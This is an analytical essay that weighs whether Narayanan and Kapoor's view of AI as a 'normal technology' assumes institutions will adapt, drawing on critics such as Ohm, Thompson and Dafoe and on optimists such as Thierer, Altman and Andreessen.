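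A person can hope for wise institutions without claiming that they will exist, so the charge is closer to one of poor planning than of determinism. It appears in the reply's appendix of "random gripes". Elsewhere in the reply, its writers call Narayanan and Kapoor about 75% allies, because both groups want transparency requirements, whistleblower protections and incident reports.

The law professor Paul Ohm makes a different objection in *The New "Normal"*, a mostly admiring review published in June 2026 in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience and too little on political economy, meaning who profits from AI and who has the power to change how people use it. He expects AI to strengthen companies that are already too powerful. If he is right, those companies could stop a regulator from acting even if it had plenty of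 time and knew exactly what to do. Ohm also finds Narayanan and Kapoor's later essays less fierce than their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, where they refused to leave AI's future to the people now in charge.

People are blunter in informal discussion online, where some complain that everyone assumes, without saying so, that the law will catch up. Others point out that slow diffusion is most reassuring in countries with capable regulators and working courts, which much of the world lacks.

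### How summaries strengthen the claim

Many people know the argument only from someone else's summary. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) lists four things he thinks Narayanan and Kapoor consider normal for a new technology. One is an early period of danger "before regulations eventually catch up and impose order", with American meatpacking and coal mining as examples. Another is a contest between attackers and defenders that reaches a new balance "without destroying the world".

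The original Knight First Amendment Institute essay is less definite. Narayanan and Kapoor cite meatpacking and mining as industries where companies competed by neglecting safety, and they call such races "highly amenable to well-understood regulatory interventions". A race can be amenable to regulation even if nobody regulates it, so Thompson has turned a claim about what regulation can do into a claim about what regulators end up doing.

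"Eventually" can also cover a very long time. In 1907 an explosion at a coal mine in Monongah, West Virginia, killed about 360 people. Congress did not give federal inspectors the right to enter mines until 1941, and it did not pass a comprehensive safety law for coal mines until 1969.

Thompson calls the essay one of the best and wisest pieces he has read about AI, and by "normal" he presumably means usual, which allows exceptions. But a critic who read only his summary could easily argue against a promise that Narayanan and Kapoor never made.

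A discussion question on the Aalborg University course page quoted earlier goes further. It attributes to Narayanan and Kapoor the claim that "existing institutions are sufficient to govern AI", although it then asks what gaps Denmark might have. The course assigns only the first and last of the essay's four parts, so students can miss the third, where the pair write that regulators have been slow to act on social media.

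The third part also contains the best support for the university's summary. Narayanan and Kapoor write there that "existing institutional controls around consequential decisions" provide several layers of protection against catastrophic misalignment. They are confident in present institutions here, but only against this one danger, and it doesn't follow that the same institutions can deal with job losses or fraud.

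Other summaries are milder or make a different mistake. The O'Reilly article lists "the need of humans to adapt" among the limits on the pace of change, which doesn't imply that they will adapt. The newsletter essay *Understanding AI as a social technology* reports the view that AI is "wildly unlikely" to fundamentally transform the human condition, but Narayanan and Kapoor attach no probabilities to their forecast.

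The original essay's title partly explains the charge. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that "AI as Technology" would have been better in an ideal world, but that it wouldn't have conveyed their opposition to treating AI as an exception. They add that they never meant to trivialise the task of adapting. If "normal" describes only the technology, the title doesn't indicate how well society will cope with it, but a reader who thinks the word also describes the outcome is likely to come away with something like Thompson's version.

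### Do they say that adaptation is certain?

The optimists don't claim that institutions are certain to adapt. They explicitly deny it when discussing benefits, cyber defences and legal services, and they show similar caution elsewhere. In a heading in their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that reaping AI's benefits "will require hard work and painful choices". They also write that even the relatively easy policies, the ones people on different sides can agree on, "will be a huge challenge in practice". They would not say that about the easy policies if they thought institutions were certain to adapt.

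They showed no more trust in institutions in their earlier work. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they mention the long-standing argument that governments are "massively underinvesting" in protection against disasters such as pandemics. Ohm's Jotwell review notes that *AI Snake Oil* calls some institutions "broken". The book describes employers, universities and criminal justice systems buying overhyped prediction software because the people in charge of purchasing can't tell it doesn't work.

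The first version of the charge fails, although a critic could quote a few flat sentences in its support. The phrase "humans will adapt" is about workers finding new tasks, and "the race goes away" describes what happens once regulation exists. The statement that "human control will remain central to AI deployment" is a forecast about the organisations that use AI, and it relies heavily on their incentive to avoid errors. That forecast may be wrong, but it isn't a promise that governments will act.

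### Do they treat adaptation as the default?

There is more evidence for the second version. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect "well-established patterns" to apply to AI "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". In the guide, they call their framework a "historically grounded default". Ohm praises this framing in his Jotwell review because it puts the burden of proof on people who think AI is unlike any earlier technology.

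Putting the burden of proof there is reasonable if the pattern is slow diffusion, which economic historians have documented for several technologies. It would be much less reasonable if the pattern included successful regulation, because anyone who doubted that regulators would act would then have to prove that they won't. Narayanan and Kapoor name only diffusion theory as the pattern, but a reader who accepts the default for diffusion may extend it to governance without noticing.

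Their choice of examples encourages this. All the industries they list as past races to the bottom eventually became much safer under American regulation. Examples from history books are mostly crises that are over, so judging from them would overstate how often institutions adapt. But companies that burn coal and oil have passed much of the cost of their emissions to other people for well over a century, and most governments still let them.

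Narayanan and Kapoor discuss social media as a failure, but one exception doesn't show how common failure is. A fair way to measure that would be to list every technology known to be seriously harmful at a given date and count how many were under effective control twenty years later. Neither side has done this, so critics can't show that failure is the default either.

The two sides have at least argued about current laws. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that rivalry with China has slowed regulation, citing 700 AI-related bills that American state legislators introduced in 2024, dozens of which passed. The AI Futures Project suspects that the figure includes any bill that mentions AI, such as an education bill with a little money for teaching people about it. It counted no enacted laws on catastrophic misalignment.

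The larger number shows that legislators were interested in AI, not that they were governing it well. The zero was out of date within months because California passed SB 53. Neither figure is much evidence of whether adaptation succeeds by default.

The second version is therefore partly right. Narayanan and Kapoor assume by default that employers will keep AI under control, and they choose historical examples that make failure look rarer than it may be. But they don't extend this assumption to public institutions, whose failures they describe in some detail.

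### Do their conclusions need adaptation to succeed?

A disclaimer can't rebut the third version of the charge, because an argument may depend on a premise its author rejects. The forecast of slow economic change doesn't depend on institutions governing AI well, since AI could spread slowly and still do a great deal of harm. Two other conclusions do depend on good governance by institutions.

One is the decision not to plan beyond the world of advanced AI that Narayanan and Kapoor describe in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. If that world arrives, they write, "we will be able to better anticipate and prepare for whatever comes next". People will surely know more by then, but that knowledge will help only if they still have time to use it and institutions that can act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power and democratic backsliding among AI's risks, and either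 could damage the institutions that would have to prepare.

The AI Futures Project answers with examples of people who wished that earlier generations had started sooner, such as on antibiotic resistance. Doctors now know far more about resistant bacteria than they did fifty years ago, but overprescribing has helped those bacteria spread in the meantime.

Postponing a plan can still be sensible if an early plan would probably address the wrong problem. In his Jotwell review, Ohm reads the pair as saying that anything people did now about the dangers of superintelligence would be aimed at the wrong problem. They don't go that far, because they recommend policies that should help whatever AI becomes. But they assume that later institutions will be reasonably capable, and they give little reason to expect it.

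The other conclusion is that policymakers should reject nonproliferation, partly because restrictions on access would weaken resilience. If the two policies compete, the choice between them depends on whether governments would really build resilience. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a good outcome is 90% with resilience, 45% with restrictions alone and 30% with neither. A government would certainly impose restrictions if its advisers recommended them, but would build resilience only with probability *a*. Advising it to build resilience then gives a better chance of a good outcome if:

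0.3 + 0.6*a* > 0.45

This holds when *a* is more than one in four. Rejecting restrictions therefore requires some confidence in governments, but far less than certainty.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the 45%, because they think restrictions make society more fragile. If restrictions were no better than doing nothing, resilience would be the better advice however small the chance that governments listened. The choice has also become less stark since May 2026, when they accepted that limiting access to the most advanced systems might gain a few months. Critics can still fairly complain that they have never said how likely they think governments are to build resilience. Without a rough estimate, nobody can check whether their advice is consistent with their doubts about governments.

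### Does anyone hold the strong position?

A critic attacks a strawman by refuting a position the target does not hold instead of the one they do. By this definition, the third version of the charge is not a strawman, even if it is wrong, because a critic may argue that a view has consequences its author denies. A critic may also attack the strong position if somebody holds it, as long as the critic says who.

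The technology policy analyst Adam Thierer is one candidate. In his 2014 essay *Muddling Through* and his book *Permissionless Innovation* from the same year, he argues that people have repeatedly learned to live with inventions that first alarmed them. When cheap cameras appeared in the late nineteenth century, for example, many people feared for their privacy. They gradually worked out manners and laws for photography, and bought cameras themselves.

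Thierer thinks new technologies typically meet resistance, then gradual adaptation, then acceptance. He generally prefers education, social norms and lawsuits after the fact to rules made in advance. He therefore treats adaptation as the default but not as guaranteed, since he would allow precautions against harms that are probable, irreversible and catastrophic. His argument doesn't depend on slow diffusion. He wants governments to let innovators move quickly, and he expects people to learn from whatever goes wrong.

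Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, comes closer to a guarantee. "Society is resilient, creative, and adapts quickly," he writes in *The Gentle Singularity* (2025). He expects whole classes of jobs to disappear, but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. But he says the good outcome depends on whether people can harness their collective will and wisdom, and he admits that some things will go very wrong. He also believes that AI's rapid takeoff has already started, so his optimism relies on society adapting quickly rather than on AI spreading slowly.

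The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is at least as confident, but about existing laws, markets and technology. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that existing laws forbid most of the crimes people might commit with AI, and that AI won't cause mass unemployment because cheaper production creates new demand. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published later that year, he writes that there is no material problem "that cannot be solved with more technology".

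Taken literally, that sentence means only that every material problem can be solved, not that it will be. Andreessen puts his faith in technology and markets, regards much regulation as an obstacle, and wants AI to spread through the economy as fast as possible. He is closer to technological determinism than to social determinism.

The most confident statements about adaptation come from people who don't think AI needs to be slow. Refuting Altman would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. Hardly anyone seems to defend combining his confidence with their timetable, and attributing that position to Narayanan and Kapoor would be a strawman.

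### Rejecting one determinism without accepting the other

Technological determinism and social determinism can both be false, so rejecting the first doesn't commit anyone to the second, although some critics may think it does. Similarly, a harvest depends on the weather, the farmer and luck, so someone who denies that the weather alone determines the harvest hasn't claimed that the farmer alone does.

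Narayanan and Kapoor sometimes seem to attribute AI's effects to society alone, which sounds like social determinism. They write in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that how fast AI methods improve is "not directly relevant" to what AI does to society.

A simple model shows why it needn't be. Let *T* be the speed at which AI improves and *S* the speed at which people and organisations can absorb the improvements. The effects of AI then arrive at the lower of the two speeds:

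speed of effects = min(*T*, *S*)

If *T* is 10 and *S* is 3, effects arrive at speed 3, and doubling *T* changes nothing. But if AI progress slowed until *T* was 1, the effects would slow too. Technology can therefore be one of the causes even when speeding it up makes no difference. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's description in the guide of certain levels of AI capability as "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact".

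The model may be wrong, for instance because AI could help organisations change faster, which would raise *S*. But even if it is right, it covers only the pace of change, so it doesn't rule out people slowly absorbing AI into a police state.

### Adaptation through competition

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a reason to doubt the assumption, common among both critics and defenders, that adaptation would be good. He observes that scholars mostly use "technological determinism" to dismiss other people's claims, and he tries to recover what is useful in the idea. His proposal, military-economic adaptationism, explains how technology could shape societies without having a will of its own.

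Societies combine technologies and institutions in different ways, and some combinations produce more wealth or military power than others. Societies with the stronger combinations tend to outgrow or conquer their rivals, unless the rivals copy them first. Over a long enough period, the institutions that remain are the ones that make good competitive use of the available technology, whether or not people like living under them.

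Japan is a good example. For more than two centuries, its Tokugawa rulers restricted foreign trade, and its weapons fell far behind Europe's. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan could not resist them. Within a few decades, a new government had built railways and a modern army and abolished the privileges of the samurai. Japanese institutions adapted, but peasants paid for much of this through a land tax, and some rioted against conscription.

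Dafoe thinks both sides of the old argument can be right at different scales, so he doesn't claim that competition determines everything. A historian who studies one arsenal over ten years will find disputes, accidents and real choices, while one who compares states over three centuries may find that those which refused to modernise their armies tended to disappear.

The same mechanism could weaken AI governance. Suppose one country makes banks explain every loan their AI systems refuse, and a neighbouring country doesn't. If the neighbour's banks grow faster and start taking over the market, legislators in the first country may repeal the rule even though most borrowers want to keep it. The legislators would have adapted to AI, perhaps quickly, but borrowers would be worse off.

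Dafoe's argument differs from the AI Futures Project's claim that the most aggressive adopters determine how fast AI spreads. His mechanism concerns which institutions survive, and it could operate over decades, so slow diffusion would not protect against it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's partial answer is that a country that uses AI carelessly suffers most of the accidents itself, so competition may reward safety, as they think it did among self-driving car companies. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they concede that governments in a conflict between great powers might accept accidents at home to help their AI industry win. They saw no sign of this in April 2025, when talk of a race with China was about building models and had not led to a similar rush to adopt them.

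Since then the European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission proposed the delay partly to make European companies more competitive. This is only weak evidence for Dafoe's mechanism, because the technical standards that companies needed were also late.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor accept a smaller version of the problem. They write that competition in legal services and scientific research is so strong that productivity gains from AI set off arms races that don't ultimately benefit society. For example, researchers who all use AI to write more grant applications may end up with the same share of the money and less time for research, even though each of them has adapted successfully to the technology.

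### How much of the charge survives

The charge is most persuasive as a complaint about emphasis. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor told policymakers that keeping control of AI requires no drastic intervention, and a reader could reasonably conclude that existing institutions are adequate. Some of the clearest warnings about governments came later, in the guide and the May 2026 essay. Narayanan and Kapoor are partly responsible if a careful and friendly reader such as Thompson comes away thinking that regulations eventually catch up.

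But the optimists have also named institutions they expect to struggle and explained why, citing causes as specific as the veto points in American government. A social determinist, as the critics use the term, would not expect such failures. The optimists also present their thesis as partly a prescription, so anyone who took it as permission to do nothing would be ignoring that part.

The charge is a strawman if it means that Narayanan and Kapoor think adaptation is assured. Critics can fairly say that Narayanan and Kapoor's historical examples make failure look too rare, and that some of their advice depends on an estimate of government action that they haven't given. Ohm and Dafoe raise a harder problem, which is that companies and governments may adapt to AI very well in ways that serve themselves and leave everyone else worse off.
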